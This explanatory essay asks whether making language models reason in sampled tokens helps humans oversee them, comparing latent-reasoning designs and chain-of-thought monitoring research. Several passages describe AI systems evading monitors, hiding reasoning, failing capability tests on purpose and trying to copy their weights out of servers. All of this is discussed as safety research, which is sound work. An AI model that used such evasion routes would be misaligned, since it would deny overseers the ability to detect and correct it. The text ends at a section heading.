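# Does Making a Model Reason in Sampled Tokens Make It Safer?

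## How a sampled token carries reasoning from one step to the next

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A program picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the network again, and by repeating this the system writes essays, proofs and computer code. Models do much better on many hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before answering. The model uses these steps as working notes, and a person or a second model overseeing it can check them for signs of deception or cheating.

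Some newer designs use latent reasoning, also known as neuralese, which carries reasoning forward as vectors of numbers, either instead of written tokens or alongside them. The obvious safety objection is that overseers can no longer read all of the reasoning. A less obvious one is that sampling itself may restrain a model, even if nobody reads the result. Having to choose one token from a fixed list at every step might, for instance, make the model commit to one line of reasoning or limit how much it can work out unseen. To judge that idea, we need to know what happens when a model samples a token.

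### One step of generation

Models process text as tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a model is multiplying 17 by 24 and has so far written "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 =".

To produce the next token, the model looks up an embedding for each token in the text so far, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers learned in training. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one position and layer is called a hidden state, and one pass through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

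At the top, the model converts the final hidden state at the last position into a score sₖ for every token k in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

The number τ is the temperature. Lowering it shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the model always outputs the top token, which is called greedy decoding. In the multiplication example, "68" might get a probability of 0.97 and three wrong numbers 0.01 each (invented figures).

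The program then samples one token at random according to the probabilities, almost certainly "68" here, and looks up its embedding. That embedding enters the bottom of the stack as the new input for the next forward pass, which can add 68 to 340.

### What the draw discards and what stays

When the program draws a token, it discards the model's final hidden state and the probabilities of the tokens it did not draw. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an online essay, describes this loss in two stages. The model first compresses its state into a probability distribution over tokens, and the draw then reduces that distribution to a single token. If the program draws "68", the embedding fed back into the model is the same whether the model gave that token a probability of 0.97 or 0.4.

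The model also has a memory called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), where every layer stores the quantities that attention will need at later positions. When the model computes the next token, it can use what the cache stores for every earlier position, so the sampled token is not the only link between steps.

The cache has a restriction, though, that much of the later argument depends on. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only higher layers can use a state that a given layer produced. Layer 30 at a new position can use what layer 29 and below computed earlier, while layer 3 can use only what layers 1 and 2 computed and the original embeddings. The output of the top layer never enters the cache, since no layer above it could use it. Wang and colleagues call the cached work "depth-frozen". A half-finished result from layer 50 can feed layer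 51, but only the sampled token can go back to layer 1 for another pass through all the layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) start from the same fact in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* when they measure how long a calculation a model can do between readable points.

So some information about the tokens that weren't sampled remains. The cache holds the results of most of the computation that ranked them, just below the top layer, and the upper layers can read these results in the next pass. The final hidden state is also recoverable in principle, because the model computed it from its fixed weights and the inputs it already had. But sampling does discard completed work, and Wang and colleagues point out that to use this work again in its lower layers, the model must either write it out in tokens or recompute it.

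### Three ways to form the next input

Latent reasoning methods change what goes back to the bottom of the stack. Write e(k) for the embedding of token k and h for the final hidden state. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, express three rules in a common notation, which in simplified form comes to this:

| What returns | Next input |
|---|---|
| Sampled token | e(k), for one k drawn with probability pₖ |
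| Soft token | Σₖ pₖ e(k), summed over the whole vocabulary |
| Continuous thought | h itself |

A soft token is a weighted average of token embeddings. In the example it would be 0.97 times the embedding of "68" plus 0.01 times the embedding of each wrong number, which is very close to "68" but shifted slightly toward the others. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to existing models of 32 and 70 billion parameters without retraining them. At each step the method keeps only the most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and averages their embeddings. When the marker for the end of reasoning becomes the most probable token, the model switches to ordinary sampling and writes its answer in text. Because these models were not trained on averaged embeddings, long runs can collapse into repetition, so Zhang and colleagues added a rule that ends the reasoning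 after several confident steps in a row.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, introduced the continuous thought as part of Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. A Coconut model has a language mode, in which it generates tokens as usual, and a latent mode, in which it takes its final hidden state directly as the next input, without first converting it into probabilities over the vocabulary.

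An ordinary model has not been trained on such inputs, so Hao and colleagues trained Coconut in stages. They began with written solutions, then replaced the first written step with one or more continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. At each stage they scored the model only on the remaining text. A continuous thought therefore only has to help predict what follows, and need not encode the step it replaced. The procedure is slow because each thought depends on the one before, and Butt and colleagues note that the computation required limited the original work to six steps.

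The latest designs feed the hidden state back along with the token. In the full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues, the next input is (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e(k)), where h is the hidden state, e(k) is the token's embedding, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token's embedding controls how much of each entry gets through. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the idea by also passing on the outputs of individual parts of the layers at the previous position. An overseer of either model still sees a normal-looking chain of thought, but the text is no longer the only information that passes through the layers again from the bottom.

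Recurrent depth leaves unchanged how each token is sampled, but lengthens the computation beforehand by running some layers several times within one forward pass. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to work this way. Two opening layers process the input, a core of four layers runs repeatedly, and two closing layers produce the probabilities. Each round of the core takes in the previous round's result and the opening layers' output. The model has eight distinct layers, but 32 rounds give it an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Users can choose more rounds for a harder problem.

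These models, also called looped transformers, are used in released products. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes one open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that sends every token through the same 22 layers twice. Raschka also thinks it highly likely that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses some form of looping, as the news outlet The Information had reported. OpenAI has not confirmed this; its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra still writes its reasoning in tokens, whether or not it uses looping.

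### Capacity and use

People who expect latent reasoning to win out often cite how much more information a hidden state can hold than a token. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so one token carries at most about 17.6 bits. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists hidden-state vectors of 8,192 numbers for the largest Llama and Qwen models it covers. At 16 bits per number, such a vector occupies 131,072 bits, roughly 7,400 times as much as a token. The gpt-oss models use vectors of only 2,880 numbers, which lowers the ratio to about 2,600.

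*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a scenario, includes a version of this calculation, which has circulated widely since. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, repeats it with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. That gives 16.6 bits per token, about the size of one of the thousands of numbers in the vector.

The calculation compares storage sizes, and neither figure measures how much information moves from step to step. A token carries 17.6 bits only if all 200,000 choices are equally likely, which almost never happens. The usual measure of uncertainty in a draw is its entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 0.24 bits for the invented probabilities in the multiplication example. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in real chains of thought also have low entropy, while a minority of uncertain ones, which it calls "forking tokens", often determine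 which way the reasoning goes. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analyzed 45.9 million tokens from three models and found that the 60% with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

Yet a token with almost no entropy can matter a great deal to the reasoning. The token "68" was easy to predict, but writing it feeds the finished product into the first layer of the next pass, so every layer can build on it. Entropy doesn't capture this benefit because it measures only how much chance contributes when the token is sampled.

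The vector's 131,072 bits similarly overstate how much of it the model uses, because they matter only to the extent that later layers respond differently when they change. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tested this for Soft Thinking. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the weights in the average had a mean entropy of 0.18 nats (0.26 bits), close to that of a 95-to-5 split between two options. The model's hidden states after a soft token were also almost identical to those after the single most probable token, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Although a soft token can blend thousands of words, in practice it was usually close to a single word. This result covers a method that involves no training, and a model that learns to use the channel could put more information into it.

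*The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a fixed vocabulary helps preserve information because picking a token removes small errors that a continuous vector would carry forward. Results from the full-bandwidth transformer give this some support. When Wang and colleagues trained it with at most two passes over each text, it became unstable once the feedback ran for longer than it had in training. But giving 3% of the training batches a third pass kept it stable over the 30 feedback steps they then tested.

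### Four properties that usually come together

A token in an ordinary chain of thought has four properties that are easy to confuse, and people arguing about its safety value often name one property while relying on another.

A sampled token is discrete. It comes from a finite list, so a log can record it exactly, and no value lies halfway between "68" and "64". It is also chosen at random, so a second run from the same point may go differently. Greedy decoding removes the randomness but keeps the token discrete. Soft tokens are continuous, and the prompt fixes the whole chain of them. Butt and colleagues made them random by adding noise to each averaged embedding, which gave reinforcement learning (training by reward) different attempts to compare.

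The third property is that gradients cannot pass through a sampled token during training, because the model chooses the token from a list. A gradient measures how a small change in each number would alter the final error, and the training program uses it to adjust the weights. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note that in current chain-of-thought models no gradient goes from the input of one forward pass back to the output of the pass before. Reinforcement learning makes successful tokens more likely without differentiating through them. Only the path through the token is blocked, since gradients still reach earlier positions through attention and shape the hidden states there to serve later ones. In Coconut, gradients also pass through the returned vector. Sheffield and colleagues worry that this would tune the vector to whatever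 is useful to the next layer, with no meaning a person could follow.

Last, the token belongs to human language. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) removes only this property. Its method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds new tokens with names such as A, B and AA, which mean nothing at the start. During part of the training, the new tokens can draw on a written solution, while the answer can draw only on the question and the new tokens, so whatever the answer needs from the solution has to pass through them. After training, the model reasons in short strings of these tokens, which are still discrete and sampled but which a reader can't understand.

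| Method | Discrete | Random | Gradient stops at the step | Human language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greedy decoding | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soft Thinking | No | No | No training involved | Blend of words |
| Soft tokens with noise | No | Yes | Yes, under reinforcement learning | Blend of words plus noise |
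| Coconut | No | No | No | No |

Coconut differs from ordinary chain of thought in all four properties. If a monitor fails to follow a Coconut model's reasoning, we can't tell from that alone whether the cause is the continuous values, the gradients that shaped them or the absence of words. Greedy decoding and Abstract Chain-of-Thought are cleaner comparisons because each changes only one property.

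## The case that the sampling step itself makes models safer

People who want models to keep reasoning in sampled tokens usually defend all four properties together. The argument that sampling itself restrains a model began on research forums and later appeared in papers from the large AI companies.

### From thinking out loud to neuralese

In 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed making language models think out loud and using the written reasoning to oversee them. Researchers had recently found that models did better at logic and mathematics when prompted to reason step by step. Lanham thought the same text could expose a model that was planning to deceive people or gain power. Researchers would first need tests of whether the written reasoning produced the answer, and then models that could pass them. Overseers could then block an action if they disapproved of the reasoning behind it. Lanham also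 suggested giving models fewer layers, so that they could work out less internally and would depend more on what they wrote.

*The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, a later forum post, turned this into a forecast that the first human-level AI systems would be built around language models, that they would solve complex tasks by writing English, and that effective plans to defeat humanity "can't be found in a single LLM forward pass". It put the chance of all three at around 20% if such systems arrived before 2030.

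In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company adds neuralese to its newest model, Agent-3, in March 2027, so the model no longer has to reason in text. The scenario compares ordinary models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to write every thought down, and neuralese to getting the memory back. Researchers who used to read the model's reasoning now have to ask it for a summary, or "puzzle over the neuralese with their limited interpretability tools". *AI 2027* also says that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the whole story more optimistic.

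*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) is a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and many other organizations. It gives two reasons why a monitor might catch misbehavior in a chain of thought. A model may tend to write down its reasoning even when it doesn't need to (propensity), and on hard enough tasks it has to (necessity). The paper considers necessity more reliable, because a model that knows someone is watching could suppress a habit. It argues that on hard tasks a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, has to use its written reasoning as working memory. It adds that people can understand this text by default, but warns that models reasoning in a continuous space might never need to verbalize anything.

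Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025) says that ten years earlier, researchers expected capable agents to reason in high-dimensional vectors that nobody could read, "but we were lucky". Korbak lists four threats and calls a move to architectures that reason in latent space "probably most worrying".

The view has since become close to official advice. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers, all else equal, "prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning" until interpretability methods offer similar insight. According to the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, the main argument in companies' risk reports now depends heavily on monitoring the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture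 on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report how much unwritten serial computation their most capable models, including internal prototypes, can do, and to let outsiders verify the figures.

### Four claims and what each assumes

The argument that sampling itself helps comes down to four claims, and each depends on a premise that could be false.

1. Sampling discards the alternatives, so the model has to settle on a plan as it goes. Hao and colleagues counted it as an advantage of Coconut that a continuous thought can keep several next steps open, where an ordinary chain of thought commits early to one. For an overseer, early commitment is useful, because one chosen path is easier to check than several mixed together. *The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* adds that nothing in a continuous vector separates an error from the message around it, so mistakes are hard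 to locate as well as to remove. The premise is that the model really follows the path it wrote, and has not kept the others going in its cache.

2. Long serial reasoning must pass through tokens. Information can get from the upper layers back to the lower ones only by way of a token, so Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough chain of dependent steps has to appear in the text at some point. For this to help with safety, the dangerous behavior must need that many steps. They think this likely for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers, but they call it an open question. As people entrust models with higher-stakes work, some harmful actions may take hardly any reasoning.

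3. A narrow channel leaves little room for hidden content. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, argues that this compression is what makes monitoring possible, because tokens are far easier to read than the internal state behind them. The premise is that whatever room remains is too small for a useful secret. That is easier to believe of one token than of a long chain: at the ceiling of 17.6 bits each, 10,000 tokens could carry 176,000 bits, more than the 131,072 in one of the large hidden states described earlier.

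4. Overseers can redraw or change each step. They can go back to any token, sample again, or write in something else and see whether the answer changes. Korbak and colleagues note that if resampling is cheap, even a monitor that raises many false alarms can be useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test in which someone rewords the reasoning without altering its meaning to a human reader; if the model then does worse, it was probably relying on something a reader could not see. The test requires a way to put chosen content back into the model, which some latent architectures may not offer. All of these methods assume that the model treats the replacement text as its own reasoning and carries on from it.

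Only the second claim follows directly from the model's architecture. The other three depend on how a model uses its tokens, which training can change.

### The argument about gradients

A further argument concerns what training does to each step of the reasoning. Suppose a Coconut model has produced a hidden state h, which becomes the next input x, and L is the error in the text that follows. To learn how to change the weights θ, the training program computes a gradient, and one part of it runs through the returned vector:

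(∂L/∂x) · (∂h/∂θ)

The first factor gives, for each number in the vector, the direction in which it should move to reduce the error. The second factor shows how changing the weights would move each number. If raising the 2,000th number slightly would help the first layer add 68 to 340, training will raise it. L measures only how well the model predicts the later text, so nothing in this calculation favors a vector that a person could understand.

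With a sampled token, x is the embedding of whichever token the program drew. If the scores change very slightly, the program almost always draws the same token, and x stays the same. Occasionally it draws a different token, and x jumps to that token's embedding. There is no slope to follow in either case, so training cannot adjust the token as if it were an internal signal.

Reinforcement learning gets around this by working with the token's probability. In its simplest form, it takes a finished chain of tokens k₁, k₂, … with reward R and moves the weights in the direction

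R · Σₜ ∇ log p(kₜ)

where p(kₜ) is the probability the model gave to token kₜ after the text before it. The gradient starts at the point where the model chose the token, so it never has to pass through the token from a later step. It also carries much less detail. R is a single number for the whole chain, and a high R makes every token in the chain more likely, including those that contributed nothing. Training can only select among tokens the model might already write, and the model learned their meanings from human text.

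Sheffield and colleagues base their case on this difference. They write that under reinforcement learning, the search "primarily happens within a distribution descended from pre-training", the initial training on human-produced data. They extend their worry about gradients to any other method that treats the tokens as continuous and makes small local changes to suit the next layer. Their argument is a prediction about training pressures, which they do not test experimentally.

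Sheffield and colleagues also recognize that gradients do not always make an output unreadable. In every ordinary transformer, the middle layers receive gradients from later positions, and the model still writes readable text because the same training teaches it to predict human language. They think a full-bandwidth transformer's text would also be readable if the model learned to imitate human text while its feedback vectors were receiving gradients. They are more worried about gradients that arrive after that initial training, when nothing keeps the output close to ordinary language.

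The usual reply is that reinforcement learning shapes tokens too, only less directly. Korbak and colleagues accept this, saying that reinforcement learning treats the chain of thought "largely the same as activations" (the numbers inside the network), since the reward depends on the final answer and affects the reasoning only through its contribution to that answer. They see this as an advantage, because a model under no pressure to make its reasoning look good may openly write down an intention that it would be penalized for showing in its answer. But the model also gets no direct reward for keeping its reasoning legible. Schulz expects that long training of this kind could let the language drift, and that length penalties could compress it until people can't follow it. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which should limit visible drift but would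 not catch new meanings hidden in normal-looking sentences.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rank kinds of intermediate step by what training optimized them for. A chain of thought from a model trained only to imitate text and please human raters comes first. One shaped by reinforcement learning for correct answers ranks lower, and they warn that much more of that training could make it less interpretable. Soft tokens rank lower again but still count as interpretable, because the method leaves the model's training unchanged. Continuous thoughts trained purely to be useful come near the bottom. So a continuous input can remain readable if training never moved it away from language. Blocking the gradient removes one strong source of pressure on discrete tokens, but they can still lose their meaning if training optimizes them strongly enough.

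Some people consider the missing gradient a loss. *Neuralese is actually probably good for alignment*, a LessWrong post, argues that developers could produce better-aligned models by sending gradients through the entire chain of reasoning, because this would let them train on problems they can grade only inexactly. The post concedes that gradients sent through many steps tend to vanish or explode, as they did in older recurrent networks.

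### Building a safety case on the chain of thought

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to Schulz, companies have mostly argued that their models are incapable of causing one, by testing for dangerous skills and showing that the models lack them. As models improve, that argument stops working. Schulz proposes still making it for a version of the model that cannot write out its reasoning, and using a monitor for the full model.

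For example, a model might try to copy itself out of the company's servers. The developer first shows that the model cannot do this without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor will notice if the model uses its chain of thought to work out how to escape. If both claims hold, the model cannot escape without writing text that reveals the attempt to the monitor.

Because of this structure, Schulz does not have to assume that models report their reasoning fully. Experiments had already found that considerations a model never mentions can determine its answer, and that some written reasoning is a justification made up afterward. Neither finding defeats the argument, because the model may write irrelevant things or do harmless work without mentioning it, as long as it cannot do the dangerous work without writing it out.

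To test the first part, evaluators run the usual tests for dangerous skills with the chain of thought blocked. These tests can overestimate the model's unaided ability if it moves its reasoning into the answer. They can also underestimate it if the model fails on purpose or if the evaluators don't try filler tokens. Some models do better when given a string of these meaningless tokens, apparently because the extra positions give them room to compute.

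For the second part, evaluators try to help the model fool the monitor. They explain how the monitoring works, suggest ways to hide, provide a private space for planning and run an automated search for better strategies. Schulz thinks a developer who relies on monitoring in wide deployment must test the model with every kind of help that could arrive in a prompt, since a deployed model may well encounter research papers describing these tricks. Reinforcement learning against the monitor is a harder case because enough of it teaches models to evade detection completely. The developer therefore has to argue that normal training applied much less pressure, and nobody yet has a rigorous way to compare the two.

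Each such argument covers one dangerous action, and a route to catastrophe that needs no monitorable reasoning requires a separate argument. A switch to neuralese would remove the text that the monitor reads. But Schulz does not require sampled tokens and deliberately allows for models like Coconut, provided that someone can translate their vectors into a form a monitor can check.

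## The case that natural language, not discreteness, does the work

Schulz allows that a translated Coconut vector could be as useful to a monitor as text is. If so, overseers may not need the sampling step. Written reasoning may instead help overseers because the model learned the meanings of its tokens from human writing. On this view, a model that reasoned in discrete symbols it had invented would be about as hard to oversee as one that passed vectors forward, even though it still chose one symbol at every step.

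Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the basic argument. A language model is first trained to predict text that people wrote, and it can only do that well if it uses words roughly as people do. When it later writes its own reasoning, the words should keep those meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a "natural language prior". The argument doesn't require tokens to be discrete.

### Four criteria for language-rooted outputs

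Sheffield and colleagues turned this idea into criteria that a company could check before it trains a model. They wanted to measure how much serial computation a model can do between readable steps, so they needed a rule for which steps count as readable. They call an output "natural-language-rooted", and count it as readable, if it meets four conditions.

The model must first have learned to produce human-understandable material at that point in its computation. The meanings come from this training, so the other conditions would protect nothing without it. Sheffield and colleagues count code, data files and images as such material, along with prose and text copied from another model's chain of thought, even if it is garbled.

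Under this rule, developers must not expand the set of possible outputs afterward. A new token, or a vector that matches no token, has no meaning from human text, so training can give it any meaning that improves the answers. Special tokens whose meaning developers fix individually, such as the end-of-text marker, are exempt.

Developers also may not retrain the model to treat its outputs as another kind of data. Without this condition, they could keep the English vocabulary but use it as a code for something else. Suppose a program draws several tokens at each step and adds their embeddings. Even if the sum equaled the embedding of a real word, it would stand for a blend of candidates, whereas the model learned to treat that word as the next item in a sentence.

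Finally, no gradient may pass back through the output from later steps. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this one, but state it separately because they consider such gradients an especially likely way for an output to become hard to monitor.

### Invented tokens and activations written as words

Abstract Chain-of-Thought replaces written reasoning with invented tokens, which breaks the rule against expanding the outputs. Ramji and colleagues at IBM gave each model 64 new tokens with random embeddings and let it write at most 128 of them per problem. After three rounds of preparatory training, they used reinforcement learning to reward token strings that led to good answers. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 90.8% of the MATH-500 problem set, writing an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. The same model trained to reason in words solved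 92.6% and wrote an average of 1,671 tokens. Shuffling the invented tokens lowered the model's score by about eight percentage points, so their order evidently carries information.

A narrow channel is not enough to protect overseers. Each abstract token is one of 64 and carries at most 6 bits, so a full string carries at most about 768 bits, no more than 44 ordinary tokens could. Yet someone who reads "C AE F A BB D" learns nothing from it. An overseer could try to build a dictionary, which would need only 64 entries, by noting which tokens appear with which problems. But the most common token, F, seems to be used in many different settings, which would make it hard to define. A dictionary could also miss some of the reasoning, because the answer draws on the hidden states stored at each token as well as on the tokens themselves. Ramji and colleagues suggest that the abstract tokens could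 give monitors something to work with, but they measured accuracy and length and did not test a monitor.

Sheffield and colleagues say this verdict depends on their choice of criteria. A simpler rule would count any step as readable if the model outputs only a few bits at that step. Companies could apply this rule with much less human judgment, but it would treat Abstract Chain-of-Thought as no more opaque than English. Sheffield and colleagues still see some merit in the rule because it classifies Coconut as opaque, and Coconut may start to outperform ordinary reasoning at a smaller training scale than invented tokens would.

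Hidden states written out as words fail the criteria for a different reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting models in which one copy of a model learns to describe a hidden state in text and another learns to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a developer who uses such a pair to connect the steps of a reasoning model. Each step's final hidden state becomes a long block of text, which the next step turns back into a vector. A log of this model would contain only words. But if the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the model would behave just like one that passed the vectors directly, and the developer could drop the text to save time. The words would be a re-encoding of another kind of data, which the criteria exclude.

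The real autoencoders offer some support for the language explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewarded only accurate reconstruction, so nothing kept the descriptions readable. When they started from unmodified copies of the model, the describing copy produced nonsense. The text stayed readable once they first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude and added a penalty for drifting away during reinforcement learning. The tokens were discrete in both cases, so the starting point and the penalty must have made the difference. Readable descriptions still contained false details, and a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage never mentioned.

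### Separating the two explanations

Most systems are either both discrete and language-rooted or neither, so we can't tell from them which property matters. The table below sorts systems by each property separately. It includes text diffusion models, which write a whole passage at once and revise it over repeated steps. Some of these, such as LLaDA and Dream, pass only tokens from one step to the next.

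| | Language-rooted | Not language-rooted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Ordinary chain of thought; LLaDA and Dream | Abstract Chain-of-Thought |
| Continuous | Disputed: Soft Thinking; the vectors in DiffusionGemma | Coconut; the feedback vectors of the full-bandwidth transformer |

Both explanations predict that ordinary chain of thought will be easier to oversee than Coconut, but their predictions differ for Abstract Chain-of-Thought and for continuous methods that stay close to words, such as Soft Thinking. If the benefit comes from sampling, Abstract Chain-of-Thought should keep much of it, because the program still discards the alternatives at each step and an overseer can log every token exactly and resample it. If the benefit comes from natural language, an overseer should lose nearly all of it with Abstract Chain-of-Thought and very little with Soft Thinking.

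Researchers disagree about whether anything belongs in the continuous, language-rooted cell. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count soft tokens as interpretable, while Sheffield and colleagues reject them because the model's initial training did not include such mixtures of tokens. By their criteria, a clear example would be a model that learned what pictures represent from human ones and reasons by generating its own. They know of no general-purpose model that does this. As far as they know, ChatGPT only transforms images it already has.

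Soft Thinking is also a poor test in practice, since Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that its mixtures usually amount to a single word. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, is a better test because its developers trained it to use continuous vectors.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. A block starts as random tokens, and the model revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, though 12 to 16 are usually enough. At each step it computes probabilities for every position. The program draws a token for each position, keeps the ones the model is confident about and replaces the others with new random tokens. For each position, it also passes on a vector computed in the same way as a soft token. A small network transforms this vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token in that position.

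Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated how much computation this allows between readable points. If the vectors are unreadable, the longest chain of dependent operations runs through all 48 steps and is up to 608,016 operations long. That is 28.6 times the 21,235 for the comparable Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. If the vectors are readable, every step ends the chain, and the maximum falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. With the usual number of steps, the 608,016 figure would be about a third as large.

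To find out which reading is right, Engels and colleagues first limited the information in the vectors. At each position they kept only the eight most probable tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. With either limit, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, while tighter limits tended to lower its scores. The model therefore needs little more than a few candidate tokens per position. But the kept tokens retained their exact probabilities, so their proportions may also carry information.

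Engels and colleagues then checked whether those candidate words made sense. Using 800 real user prompts, they counted a candidate as understandable if it matched, or was close in meaning to, a token in the finished text at the same position or within ten positions of it. With the 3% threshold, over 85% of candidates qualified even at the earliest steps. The top-eight rule gave a worse result, because once the model has settled on a word, the other seven are close to noise. Engels and colleagues say they cannot be sure that these words are only noise.

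Their last test gave monitors the full output of both models. In some cases the monitor had to determine whether a change to the prompt had influenced the answer, and in others it had to identify which of several known routes the model had taken to a solution. The monitors did about equally well on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, although DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought.

These results suggest that continuous vectors can remain readable if the design keeps them close to words. They are weaker evidence that sampling is unnecessary, because DiffusionGemma also samples tokens at every step and passes only the finished tokens from one block to the next. The monitoring tests covered outputs many blocks long, so the model had to put its reasoning into ordinary tokens every 256 positions. Engels and colleagues note that monitors might do worse within a single block.

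Readable intermediate states also don't always reveal how the model got from one to the next. When DiffusionGemma was asked to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then explain its answer, it first wrote 9, worked through the explanation after it, and then changed the 9 to 8. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. It sometimes wrote the number, used it to compute later ones and only then replaced it, so the finished text omitted a value that the calculation had needed. An overseer could recover that value from the intermediate steps, but an ordinary chain of thought is easier to follow because later steps cannot rewrite earlier ones.

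Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as an architecture with high opaque depth. They welcome attempts to read its vectors but predict that such attempts will become less effective as models grow. Engels and colleagues share some of this concern and warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors of future models much more opaque.

### When written reasoning drifts

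Heavy reinforcement learning can make ordinary tokens harder to understand too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese in its chains of thought. The evaluation group METR found fragments such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives these examples and cites Jose (2025), who found that deleting unreadable passages made models perform considerably worse, so at least some of the strange text was useful.

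Sullivan and Koller define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = 𝔼ₓ [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where x is a question, P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Drift is high if the model gives a low probability to things people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples keeps drift below a finite limit. Reinforcement learning for correct answers sets no such limit, because any chain of thought that leads to the right answer earns the full reward.

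Sullivan and Koller also prove that capping drift always caps the reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers must accept more drift to keep improving models this way. The theorem doesn't establish that conclusion. To earn the maximum reward, a model has to become certain of the right answer. That certainty alone makes drift infinite under their definition, because people would sometimes give other answers. A model could therefore have infinite drift while writing flawless English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning followed by a correct answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. But a model might also solve such a problem with a new argument in ordinary words, and the definition would count that as drift too.

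Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school math problems, with five runs each of imitating written solutions and of reinforcement learning. Three other models then saw part of each solution, without the question, and guessed which answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were worse after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference, but it could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift appears when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement-learning runs were also worse at reading one another's solutions than the imitation-trained models were, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

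The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their drift was much milder than that in the GPT-5 fragments. But all the models sampled discrete tokens throughout and had learned those tokens from human text, and neither fact kept their reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues accept that learning tokens from human text doesn't guarantee legibility. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during training still meets their criteria, because they want a rule that companies can apply in advance. They considered requiring the text to stay legible, but fear that companies would then train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less honest. They also suspect that legibility will be easier to preserve in models with little room for opaque computation.

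### A comparison that could settle it
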